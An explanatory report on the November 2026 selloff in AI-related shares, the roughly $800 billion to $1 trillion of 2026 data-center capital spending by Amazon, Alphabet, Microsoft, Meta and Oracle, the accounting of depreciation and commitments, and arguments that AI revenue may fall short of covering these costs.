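# AI capital spending near $1 trillion and the revenue gap behind the November 2026 selloff

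## What happened in November 2026 and the accounting needed to follow the argument

In November 2026, shares in companies that supply, build or rent out computing for artificial intelligence (AI) fell sharply in the United States, Asia and Europe. Spending on data centers, the buildings that house the specialized chips AI models run on, was approaching $1 trillion for the year. Investors had begun to doubt that AI would produce enough profit and productivity to justify the cost of the chips and data centers, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

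A company must pay for chips and buildings before it can sell anything made with them. The revenue that follows is uncertain because it depends on what customers will pay for AI over the following years. The "revenue gap" is the difference between the revenue AI brings in, or that investors expect it to bring in, and the revenue needed to cover its costs and pay those investors a return.

### The selloff by date

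The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the shares listed on the technology-heavy Nasdaq exchange, reached its record high on October 6, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The S&P 500, which covers about 500 of the largest US companies, also set a record that month. By November 2, losses on US and Asian exchanges had passed $2 trillion, according to Machado da Costa's *Temor com IA faz mais de 2 trilhões de dólares evaporarem* (2026). The selloff was therefore under way before the event most reports link to it.

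That event was the US midterm election of November 3. The Democratic Party won, which raised fears that data-center construction would slow. Technology shares fell on Wednesday, November 4, but the largest cloud companies and the wider market held up, so the day was milder than later summaries suggest. The percentages published for that week imply that the S&P 500 closed that day about 1.5 percent above its end-of-October level.

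Stocks fell broadly on Thursday, November 5. The S&P 500 lost 4.4 percent, and the Nasdaq 100, which tracks the largest nonfinancial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, lost 6.4 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI investment fears drive global stock sell-off*. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped 1,833 points. The Nasdaq Composite entered a "correction", a fall of 10 percent from a recent peak, according to International Business Times UK's *Stock Markets Plunge as Dow Sheds 1,833 Points* (2026).

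Asian markets fell the most on Friday. Japan's Nikkei 225 lost about 6 percent. South Korea's Kospi dropped by more than 8 percent during the session, which triggered an automatic 20-minute trading halt, and closed down 6.02 percent. Chip and technology companies make up a larger share of those indexes than of most others. Europe's Stoxx 600 lost only about 1 percent. US shares had begun to recover by the close, leaving the S&P 500 up 0.3 percent on the day but down 2.7 percent for the week.

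The selloff then paused. The S&P 500 gained 2.5 percent in the week to November 13, according to CNA's *Stocks fall but Wall Street notches a winning week* (2026), although it fell on the last two days.

The second wave was larger than the first, though November 5 holds the single-day record. On November 19 the S&P 500 fell for the sixth straight session and more than 90 percent of its companies lost ground, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). On Friday, November 20, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.28 percent and the S&P 500 fell 3.70 percent, and both the S&P 500 and the Dow entered correction. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) called it the worst week for all three indexes since early April 2025. Over the week's five sessions, the S&P 500 lost 8.6 percent and the Nasdaq Composite lost 10 percent, measured from the previous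 Friday's closing prices in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026).

Prices rebounded the following week, which was shortened by Thanksgiving and was the market's strongest in more than a year (Troise, 2026, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*). The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite were still on track for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). The last session of the month also ended higher (Revell, 2026, *Stocks wrap up negative November on a positive note*). On December 4, AI shares fell again after reports of weak revenue at OpenAI, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) gives closing prices almost identical to those of a week before.

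| Close | S&P 500 | Distance from October record | Nasdaq Composite | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 13 | 7,561.67 | −3.3% | 25,136.27 | Xinhua |
| November 19 | 7,175.83 | −8.2% | 23,879.20 | ABC News |
| November 20 | 6,910.39 | −11.6% | 22,617.73 | Xinhua |
| November 27 | 7,298.34 | −6.6% | 24,129.50 | Reuters |
| December 4 | 7,297.07 | −6.6% | 24,186.78 | Xinhua |

The third column shows distances from a record of about 7,817, the level implied by the 8.2 percent decline that ABC News gives for November 19. By early December the S&P 500 had recovered a little over 40 percent of what it lost between the October record and November 20, and it was 6.6 percent above its level at the start of the year.

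The selloff also narrowed. Nearly everything fell on November 19. On December 4 the S&P 500 lost about 1.5 percent even though more of its members rose than fell, because the losses were concentrated in a few very large technology companies.

### How much value the falls erased

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by the number of its shares. When journalists say that a selloff "wiped out" trillions, they mean that investors' shares are now worth that much less, although no cash has left the companies.

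For November 5 alone, four figures circulated:

- about $2.5 trillion off the US market, a CNN figure that Webindia123's *AI investment fears wipe out $2.5 trillion from US markets* (2026) relayed
- $2.9 trillion off the companies in the S&P 500, a one-day record, in Euronews' *Global stock rout deepens after worst US chip sell-off since 2020* (2026)
- $3 trillion off "Wall Street", in International Business Times UK
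- $3.2 trillion off the whole US market, a Financial Times estimate that Hürriyet Daily News cited

Three of these figures roughly agree. The S&P 500 makes up most of the US market, so a loss of $2.9 trillion in the index is consistent with $3.2 trillion for the whole market, and $3 trillion is a rounded version of either. The $2.5 trillion figure doesn't fit, because the whole market could have lost less than the S&P 500 only if the smaller companies outside the index had gained some $400 billion on a day of general selling. The lower figure most likely dates from earlier in the session or covers fewer companies. About $3 trillion is a reasonable estimate of the day's loss.

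The total for the longer period is less certain. The figure of nearly $9 trillion for stock markets worldwide comes from Press TV's *Global stock markets lose nearly $9 trillion as AI selloff rattles investors* (2026), published on November 21 by Iran's state broadcaster, and its starting date is unconfirmed. The S&P 500's loss since its October record can be estimated from its fall on November 5. If 4.4 percent of the index was worth $2.9 trillion, the whole index was worth about $66 trillion before that fall and slightly more at its record. A drop of 11.6 percent from the record comes to about $7.8 trillion. That matches the loss of close to $8 trillion in RT en Español's *Números en rojo* (2026), from a Russian state outlet whose numbers would otherwise deserve some caution.

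Including US companies outside the index, in the same proportion as on November 5, brings the American loss since October to roughly $8.6 trillion. If the global total of $9 trillion were counted from the same date, it would leave almost no losses for Tokyo, Seoul, Taipei and Europe, which is hard to believe. The US loss was a little over $6 trillion whether counted over November or only over the week to November 20, and the remainder looks reasonable for the rest of the world. The $9 trillion therefore probably covers a few weeks at most, and the worldwide loss from the October peak to the November low was probably larger. The figure is safer to use as an order of magnitude.

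International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026) reports a $6 trillion loss in AI shares. It appeared on November 16, before most of the second wave's losses, when the S&P 500 was about $2 trillion below its record. AI shares could lose three times as much as the index because many of them trade in Asia or outside the S&P 500, and because other American shares had been rising in the meantime. Until mid-November, money was largely moving out of AI and into other investments, and the general fall came the following week.

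### Spending, depreciation and free cash flow

Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Wages and electricity reduce profit in the year the company owes them, but the price of a chip is spread over the years the company expects to use it. Each year's share, called depreciation, reduces that year's profit.

Take a company that earned $70 billion last year, in cash and in profit alike, and bought no equipment. This year its business grows and brings in $95 billion. It also buys $100 billion of chips, which it expects to use for five years. (Leave out taxes, interest and older equipment.)

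The $95 billion is the company's operating cash flow, the cash its business generates before capital spending. Free cash flow is what remains after that spending:

$$95 - 100 = -5 \text{ billion dollars}$$

Profit bears only a fifth of the cost of the chips this year:

$$95 - \frac{100}{5} = 75 \text{ billion dollars}$$

The company has spent $5 billion more than it took in, and it must cover the gap by drawing on savings, borrowing or selling new shares. Yet it reports a profit 7 percent higher than last year's. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures cash and the second measures profit, so one analyst can point to record earnings while another points to a company using up its cash.

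The picture changes if the company keeps buying. Suppose it spends $100 billion on chips every year:

| Year | Cash spent on chips ($bn) | Depreciation charged to profit ($bn) | Cost not yet charged ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 | 180 |
| 4 | 100 | 80 | 200 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Spending stays level while the annual charge against profit grows fivefold. To report the same $75 billion profit in year five as in year one, the business must bring in $175 billion instead of $95 billion. If it brings in less, profit falls years after the spending decision that caused the drop, and the company can't undo it by cutting back. If it stops buying chips after year five, its cash position improves at once, but the earlier purchases still reduce profit by $80 billion in year six and $60 billion in year seven.

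Another risk comes from the cost in the last column, which the company has paid in cash but not yet counted against profit. The company records this cost as an asset on the assumption that the chips will keep earning money. If they stop, it has to charge the rest against profit all at once. The assumed life of the chips also affects profit from the first year. If it were three years instead of five, the first-year charge would be $33 billion, and profit would fall to about $62 billion instead of rising to $75 billion. How long the chips actually last is disputed.

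Depreciation also starts only when an asset is ready for use. A half-built data center takes cash every month but adds no depreciation, so in a construction boom reported profit lags even further behind cash spending than the table shows.

### Who pays whom

End-user revenue is the money that enters the AI industry from its final customers, the people and businesses that pay for AI products. They may pay for a monthly chatbot subscription or for the use of a model inside a company's own software.

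Much of it goes to AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the models. The labs need enormous amounts of computing and rent most of it. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, in the middle of the second wave.

Two kinds of company rent computing capacity to AI developers. The hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-center companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Most of them have large established businesses in advertising, software or retail that generate cash to pay for much of the construction. The neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are smaller companies that buy AI chips and rent them out, and they rely heavily on borrowing. Hyperscalers can also be customers of neoclouds. Microsoft, for instance, rents data-center capacity from Nebius and two other small operators, IREN and Nscale, and Reuters reported on November 5 that Microsoft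 was tightening its oversight of some of those projects. Several hyperscalers also develop their own models, and Meta uses much of its computing for its own products.

Both groups of landlords pay the chipmakers. Nvidia is the most important, and the others include Advanced Micro Devices and Broadcom. Micron, Samsung and SK hynix supply memory chips. Some of the money also goes to builders, makers of power equipment and electricity companies.

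The chipmaker is paid at the start, while everyone else waits for a return. When a hyperscaler buys $100 billion of chips, the chipmaker reports $100 billion of revenue around the time of delivery, while the buyer charges $20 billion a year against its profit. Their combined accounts therefore make the sector look very profitable in the first year, before any final customer has paid. High chip sales indicate how much the industry is spending, but they are poor evidence of whether that spending will pay off.

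The other mistake is adding up revenue along the chain. Suppose customers pay an AI lab $30 billion in a year, and the lab pays $25 billion of it to a cloud company for computing. The two companies report $55 billion of AI revenue between them, but only $30 billion came from outside. The lab may also pay part of its computing bill with money raised from investors, which the cloud company records as revenue even though no end user paid it. Over the life of the chips, investor money can delay the need for end-user revenue but not replace it. For the $100 billion purchase to pay off, that revenue has to cover the chips at $20 billion a year, plus electricity, buildings, staff and the lab's own research, and leave a return for everyone who put up the money.

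## What the near-$1 trillion of spending in 2026 includes

The five main hyperscalers do most of the spending. Each reports its capital spending every quarter and gives investors a forecast for the year, called guidance. Optimists and pessimists about AI use the same reports, but the totals they quote for 2026 range from about $745 billion to $1 trillion. The totals differ mostly because they cover different companies and treat leased equipment differently.

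### What each company plans to spend

Amazon has the largest budget. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors on October 29 that the company still expected to spend $220 billion in 2026, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. In February it had planned to spend $200 billion. It spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter, and management expects to spend considerably more in 2027, according to a report on the same call by 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

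Capital spending at Alphabet, Google's parent, has risen every quarter for a year, from $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. To meet its plan for the year, the company must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. That would bring the full-year total to between $195 billion and $205 billion, with about a third of it spent in the last three months. Fourth-quarter spending would have to be at least 23 percent higher than third-quarter spending, so some of it could easily slip into 2027.

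Microsoft spent $45.2 billion from July to September, less than analysts had predicted, and expects to spend more than $50 billion in the current quarter. Its fiscal year starts in July, but its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, also put spending for calendar 2026 at about $170 billion (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

Meta now expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026, having raised the bottom of that range by $5 billion in October (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Analysts' average forecast of about $140 billion is almost double what Meta spent in 2025.

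Oracle is the smallest of the five and the hardest to fit into a calendar year. Its guidance of $90 billion to $95 billion (Holloway, *Oracle Q1 Results*, 2026) covers the twelve months to May 2027. Oracle spent $28.5 billion in the first of those four quarters, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier (凤凰网, *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元*, 2026). If the guidance holds, its spending must fall to an average of between $20 billion and $22 billion a quarter for the remaining three.

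The five-company total for 2025 in the table below comes from *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution. Alphabet's 2025 figure is calculated from its quarterly spending and growth rates, and Meta's from the comparison with 2026.

| Company | 2025 ($bn) | Latest quarter ($bn) | 2026 guidance ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 128 | 75.9 | about 220 |
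| Alphabet | about 91 | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | – | 45.2 | about 170 |
| Meta | a little over 70 | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | – | 28.5 | 90–95 (year to May 2027) |
| All five | more than 400 | 235.9 | 810–835 |

The 2025 total leaves at least $110 billion or so for Microsoft and Oracle together.

### Why the totals differ

Without Oracle, the guidance for the other four companies totals $720 billion to $740 billion. Herrera gives a total of more than $700 billion for these four. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gives $745 billion in a count from the end of July, which seems to cover the same companies. Adding Oracle produces the $810 billion to $835 billion in the table, which agrees with Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of more than $800 billion for five companies. The comparison is slightly inexact because only seven months of Oracle's fiscal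 year fall in 2026.

Another common figure is $790 billion. Gerut takes it from Visible Alpha, an S&P Global business that collects analysts' forecasts. Visible Alpha's total for 2025 is $404 billion, so close to Van Nieuwerburgh's that it probably covers the same companies.

The total reaches $1 trillion only if other builders spend $165 billion to $190 billion. Many could contribute, including neoclouds, Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba, AI labs that build their own sites, and developers that build data centers and lease them to the hyperscalers. The five-company totals exclude all of these but include what the five spend outside the United States. A worldwide total of $1 trillion is therefore plausible, but a wider count is more likely to include the same data center twice.

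Companies' capital spending figures differ mainly in how they treat leases. Under US accounting rules, a lease that comes close to a purchase is a finance lease, and one that resembles ordinary renting is an operating lease. Companies choose whether to include finance leases in the capital spending they announce. Alphabet reports the cash it pays for property and equipment, and Amazon's $220 billion is also a cash figure, so neither total includes the full value of the data centers the company rents. Microsoft seems to include at least some rented capacity. Hood linked its lower-than-expected spending last quarter to outside suppliers that delivered capacity late, and such a delay could reduce Microsoft's capital spending only if the company counts some of that capacity.

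Suppose a neocloud buys $10 billion of chips and rents them to Microsoft under a lease that Microsoft treats as capital spending. Each company then reports roughly $10 billion of capital spending, so a total that includes both would be about $20 billion for one set of chips.

Adding Oracle's full $90 billion to $95 billion of capital spending to its customers' own spending may similarly count some money twice. Some customers pay in advance or bring their own hardware, and Oracle expects its capital spending net of these contributions to be no more than $70 billion, according to 龙, in *甲骨文电话会*. Customers would then cover at least $20 billion of the total.

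The narrower totals also leave out hardware that a company intends to sell, which goes into inventory and is not capital spending. Alphabet now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, and it put about $11 billion of cash into inventory in the first nine months of 2026. Its earnings release does not explain the increase, though the new chip business is an obvious possible cause. If so, the hardware will be counted only when another company buys it.

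About $800 billion is therefore the firmest number for 2026, because it rests on the guidance of five named companies.

### How much of the spending is for AI

The company totals include all capital spending, not just spending on AI. The $220 billion for Amazon, the largest online retailer in the United States, covers robots and satellites as well as data centers. Even within a data center, the split between AI and other uses is unclear, since the same building and power supply can serve ordinary cloud storage or an AI model.

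Amazon's purchases of property and equipment, net of proceeds from sales and incentives, rose by $94.8 billion in the year to September, from about $116 billion the year before. Amazon (2026) attributes the increase primarily to AI.

Spending before the boom allows a rough estimate of AI's share. In 2020 the five companies together spent about $97 billion, nearly all of it on offices, warehouses and conventional cloud computing rather than today's AI systems. If their non-AI spending were still $97 billion, AI would account for almost nine-tenths of the 2026 total. That share is too high, because conventional cloud computing and online retail have grown since 2020. If non-AI spending had doubled, AI's share would be about three-quarters. A reasonable estimate is that the five will spend between $600 billion and $725 billion on AI this year.

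### From $97 billion to more than $1 trillion

The five companies' spending grew by about a third a year on average between 2020 and 2025, from $97 billion to more than $400 billion, and is roughly doubling in 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that 2026 spending will exceed the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time, which is why outside money has become important.

Forecasters expect spending to keep growing in 2027, but more slowly. The Wall Street consensus is about $1.1 trillion. Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion, which matches the Visible Alpha figures that Gerut reports, and S&P expects $1.3 trillion from six companies. Part of the gap between S&P's forecast and the consensus must come from the extra company S&P includes.

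On those figures, spending grows by 96 percent in 2026 and 52 percent in 2027, but the dollar increases are almost equal, at $386 billion and $410 billion. The dollar amount matters more to chip suppliers than the percentage, and a forecast of slower growth still implies that they will sell far more than they do now.

Visible Alpha's numbers predate Meta's October 21 results and the worst of the selloff. Until then, forecasts had mostly been rising. Analysts had raised their estimate of Meta's 2026 spending by more than $14 billion since April, and Amazon raised its own plan by 10 percent in July. It is unclear whether lower share prices and more nervous lenders will reverse that pattern.

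Van Nieuwerburgh's longer-range estimates cover only the United States but include every kind of builder. He expects data centers with a combined capacity of 183 gigawatts to be complete by 2032, and another 118 gigawatts to be finished later. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. He puts the investment at $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of about 3.6 percent of US economic output each year. That is a larger share of the economy than the country spent in any of its major canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms.

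This projection warrants more caution than the 2027 forecasts. If the five companies' spending stands in for the total in 2025 and 2026, about $9 trillion remains for the following six years, or $1.5 trillion a year. Spending would have to rise above the highest 2027 forecast and stay there. Electricity is also a constraint. Van Nieuwerburgh compares the annual power use of a 200-megawatt campus running continuously to that of 170,000 average American households. At that rate, 183 gigawatts (183,000 megawatts) would be enough for about 155 million households, more than the country has.

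### What a gigawatt costs

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that one gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $41 billion, based on the cost of a typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI models.

Not all of the 200 megawatts reaches the computers. Cooling and other building systems take some, and he assumes that a campus draws 1.2 watts for every watt its computing equipment uses:

$$\frac{200}{1.2} \approx 167 \text{ megawatts for computing}$$

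The computing equipment comes in cabinets called racks. His estimate uses Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 AI chips and draws about 142 kilowatts. A conventional server rack often draws between 5 and 10 kilowatts. At 142 kilowatts each, 167 megawatts is enough for about 1,170 racks, which cost $4.7 billion at about $4 million each. The rest of the installed computing system brings the computing total to $5.6 billion.

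| Part of the campus | 200 megawatts ($bn) | One gigawatt ($bn) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 5.6 | 28 | 68% |
| Data center building and its systems | 2.2 | 11 | 27% |
| Additional power infrastructure | 0.4 | 2 | 5% |
| Total | 8.2 | 41 | 100% |

On these assumptions, a gigawatt of capacity contains about 420,000 chips. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts to customers between June and August, with more than 300,000 chips, according to 龙. That is at least 350,000 chips per gigawatt, which is reasonably close to the estimate given that sites use different chips and companies measure capacity differently.

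Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a higher price of about $50 billion per gigawatt in Berlin on October 21, according to the financial newsletter *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The newsletter's own figures imply a range of $43 billion to $57 billion. Newer and more expensive chips could explain much of the difference, since computing equipment is the largest item and its price changes with each generation. The $41 billion estimate is on the low side of current figures, so using it to calculate how much AI must earn would slightly understate the amount.

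If the five companies spent their whole 2026 budget on AI campuses that they owned, they could build about 20 gigawatts at $41 billion per gigawatt, or 16 at $50 billion. Their other spending reduces that capacity, but leasing increases it, because a company that rents the building and power supply and buys only the computing equipment pays $28 billion per gigawatt up front instead of $41 billion. The remaining $13 billion is someone else's capital spending, which the tenant repays through years of rent. Two companies with the same capital spending can therefore add very different amounts of capacity, because one may lease more and owe more rent.

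### The $3 trillion of commitments

Companies can change their spending guidance whenever they report results, but signed contracts are harder to get out of. By the end of October, the five companies had committed more than $3 trillion to data centers, leases and energy, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet accounted for more than $1 trillion of that. The total equals three to four years of the five companies' capital spending at the 2026 pace.

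Much of the $3 trillion in commitments is future capital spending, so it would be a mistake to add that figure to the $800 billion. When a supplier delivers chips that Alphabet ordered last year, the commitment shrinks and capital spending grows. Other commitments never become capital spending, such as those for electricity, which is a running cost.

A purchase commitment also stays off the buyer's balance sheet until the supplier delivers (Sean, 2026, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*). A company can therefore owe hundreds of billions of dollars under signed contracts while its reported debts look modest. Sean adds that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon do not count these commitments the same way. Any sum across companies, including the $3 trillion, is therefore approximate.

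Alphabet's third-quarter filing is an example of what a total near $1 trillion can include. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, which cover chips, servers and electricity but also video rights that have little to do with AI. Another $130.5 billion is for data center and energy leases that have not yet started. The total of about $1.05 trillion equals roughly five years of Alphabet's capital spending at the 2026 rate. Some of the chips may be for systems that Alphabet will sell to other companies, and those buyers would then pay for them.

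Alphabet has separately guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations for data centers and power equipment. It would have to pay only if those companies failed to, so the guarantees are a risk rather than planned spending.

The commitments have grown quickly. In August, *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) put Google's share of a narrower total at $811 billion. If that figure and the $924.4 billion measure the same thing, Alphabet added more than $110 billion of purchase commitments in about three months. The group's rise from nearly $2 trillion to more than $3 trillion is less informative because the August total covered hardware and memory and included Apple, whereas the October total also covers leases, buildings and energy.

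The contracts vary widely in length, and Alphabet's extend past 2031. The $3 trillion that large technology companies have allocated to AI mixes near-term spending with pledges that run for decades, according to *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي* in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية. A chip order due next spring and the twentieth year of a power contract count equally in the total, but the chip order puts far more pressure on a company's cash in 2027.

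How much of the $3 trillion the companies could cancel is uncertain because it depends on the terms of individual contracts. Late delivery is one possible ground for cancelling. The buyer does not owe the price of a server or the rent on a building until the supplier provides it, and may be able to withdraw if the delay is long enough. Microsoft had delivery delays last quarter, but it still wanted the capacity and said that demand exceeded its supply.

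Chip orders are probably the easiest to renegotiate while demand is strong, since the supplier can sell the same chips to someone else. In a slump, the supplier would have few other buyers and a strong reason to hold the customer to the contract. Leases and power contracts are tied to particular sites, so a company that no longer needed one would have to find another tenant, pay to end the agreement or keep paying for unused capacity.

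## The case that revenue will fall short of the spending

Most chip, lease and power contracts require companies to pay whether or not AI revenue grows as they hope. People who expect a shortfall argue that AI revenue will arrive too late, or leave too little after costs, to give investors the return they could have earned elsewhere. They usually still consider AI useful, and many expect its revenue to grow quickly for years.

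In a note at the end of November, Mark Zandi, chief economist at the research firm Moody's Analytics, said he expects AI revenue in 2030 to be about $120 billion less than the industry needs. Annual growth of about 40 percent instead of 35 percent would close the gap. On his forecast, AI still earns a little over 4 percent on the capital invested, but that is about half of what investors require and less than a ten-year US government bond pays, according to 金融界's *赞迪警告AI行业2030年收入缺口预计约1200亿美元，AI股或迎较大幅度调整* (2026).

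Zandi's chart also shows the shortfall as temporary, peaking around 2030 and ending in the mid-2030s when revenue overtakes the required amount, according to 金融界's *AI放缓将冲击股债？* (2026). He warns of several years of poor returns. *AI investors face a 'looming math problem,' warns top economist* (Pringle, 2026) reports his comparison with the internet, whose economic potential investors judged correctly, though many of them still lost money.

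The research firm Gartner expects a far larger shortfall. It estimates that data centers need a total of $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 but will earn no more than $3.6 trillion, according to *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026). That is at most 42 percent of the revenue needed over the whole period, while Zandi expects the industry to earn about 85 percent of what it needs in 2030.

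In 2024 David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia posed AI's "$600 billion question", which was where the industry would find that much revenue a year to pay for its infrastructure. The largest builders have roughly tripled their spending since then, and Cahn now estimates that this year's spending alone must bring in $1.5 trillion from end customers over the life of the equipment.

### Fixed payments and uncertain revenue

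Brian Judge, who directs research at a program on finance and democracy at the University of California, Berkeley, asks in *Brian Judge homes in on the growing mismatch* whether data centers will bring in enough cash to repay their creditors on time. People often confuse that question with whether AI is a bubble or whether it will transform the economy. A loan sets the amount and date of each payment in advance, but the AI revenue meant to cover those payments is only a forecast.

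Suppose the owners of a data center expect to collect $150 million a year in rent for its computing power. They pay $30 million for electricity and staff and $100 million to their lenders, which leaves them $20 million. If rents fall by 20 percent, they collect $120 million and have $90 million left after running costs. They are then $10 million short of the loan payment, even though every chip is still in use.

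Leases place a similar obligation on tenants. In the March draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's Ratings estimate that the hyperscalers have about $970 billion of lease commitments. Meta, for example, plans to occupy the Hyperion data center project from 2029. Investors lent $27 billion toward its cost of about $30 billion, and the debt runs until 2049. Meta has agreed to five consecutive four-year leases and may leave at each renewal. If it leaves and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. That guarantee would cost Meta the most when demand for AI computing was weak, because the site would then sell for the least.

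Zandi expects debt for AI infrastructure to rise from nearly $300 billion now to more than $1 trillion in 2030. Over the same period, he expects interest cover, which is operating profit divided by interest payments, to fall from about 7 to 2.5. Profit could then drop by only 60 percent and still cover the interest, compared with 86 percent now. That margin is reasonable for an industry average, but it would be much smaller for the companies that borrow most.

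Pringle reports that Zandi puts the after-tax shortfall at about 12 percent of all the capital invested in AI and 18 percent of the capital from shareholders, who absorb losses before lenders do. Those figures imply that shareholders supply about two-thirds of the money.

Judge goes further, writing that data-center debt will exceed mortgage debt by the end of the decade if current trends persist. This is hard to believe because Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, more than Van Nieuwerburgh expects all builders to invest in US data centers through 2032, counting both borrowed money and their own. Judge's point about fixed payments does not depend on debt growing that large.

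The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, rated the risks to the economy and the financial system as moderate in its January bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026). It added that the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations, and that share prices had run far ahead of prices in debt markets.

### Why the revenue may arrive late

A company can buy access to an AI model in minutes, but to reorganize an insurance claims department around it, the company must connect its records, decide who checks the output, retrain staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. According to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen, technologies with uses across the whole economy tend to improve and get cheaper first, then companies adopt them widely, and measurable gains in productivity come last.

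The delay matters because the equipment ages while companies wait for customers. A chip bought in 2026 and used for five years earns nothing from customers who arrive in 2033. The building and its power supply would still be useful then, but they make up only about a third of the cost of an AI campus.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, finds "zero financial payoff" from AI outside the largest technology companies, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. This is weak evidence that AI will not pay off later, because most companies would have nothing to show for it early in a slow adoption even if it eventually did. But it does suggest that many customers are paying for AI out of their budgets rather than out of gains it has produced, and they can cut those budgets quickly.

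Slok's colleague Robert Bittencourt is more optimistic. He thinks AI revenue can grow as much as it needs to over the next two years if it keeps growing at recent rates, though those rates will be harder to sustain as revenue gets larger. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026), based on the work of the finance professor Jessica Wachter, reports that productivity may have to nearly triple, or the spending could become the largest misallocation of capital in history.

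### Why customers may keep most of the gains

Even rapid adoption would not guarantee profits. AI could raise productivity enormously and still earn its builders little, according to *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. That would be very good for most people, because they would get the benefits at a low price.

Suppose a task costs a company $100 to do by hand, and an AI system can do it for $10, of which $6 pays for chips and buildings and $4 for electricity and other running costs. A sole seller could charge nearly $100. Two sellers with equally good systems would undercut each other until the price was close to $10, and the customer would save about $90.

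The price can fall further if the sellers have built too much. They have already paid for the chips and buildings, so any price above $4 is better than leaving the machines idle. At $5, customers are happy and the machines are busy, but the sellers lose $5 on every task.

Zandi also expects competition to keep prices down. This effect is stronger when the products are similar. A lab with a clearly better model can charge more, but only until rivals catch up.

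### Why the industry may build too much

Suppose customers will need 100 gigawatts of AI computing in 2029, and five companies each expect to win 30 percent of that market. Together they build 150 gigawatts. No single plan is absurd, and the mistake becomes obvious only when the sites open, years after the companies ordered the equipment. Fear of losing customers to rivals makes the problem worse, because companies would rather build too much and hope to grow into the extra capacity.

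Van Nieuwerburgh thinks AI will follow the usual property cycle, in which oversupply makes prices collapse. "I don't see why this time is different," he told reporters in September (Brown, 2026, *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*).

Van Nieuwerburgh's own projections, however, include many cancellations. He expects builders to finish roughly 300 gigawatts and assumes they never complete another 227, or 43 percent of the combined total, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). In the March draft, he also notes that shortages of power and chips could hold back new supply and make existing data centers more valuable. Whether the cancellations prevent a glut depends on when they happen. A company loses little by dropping a site before construction starts, but it has already spent much of the money by the time a campus is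 half-finished.

### How AI compares with earlier investment booms

Van Nieuwerburgh compares the AI buildout with four earlier American booms by their average yearly share of GDP. His figures changed between March and September. The September figures below for railroads and telecommunications come from EconoTimes.

| Boom | March draft | September paper |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.24% (1870–1890) |
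| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% | – |
| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% | – |
| Telecommunications and fiber, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1.10% |
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 2.8% | 3.63% |

The AI figure rose because projected investment rose from $8.2 trillion in March, for 200 gigawatts of new capacity, to $10.3 trillion in September. *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) gives $9 trillion and 3.22 percent, apparently from another version of the paper. AI leads the railroads by 17 percent on the March figures and 62 percent on the September ones, so its higher rank is more certain than the size of its lead.

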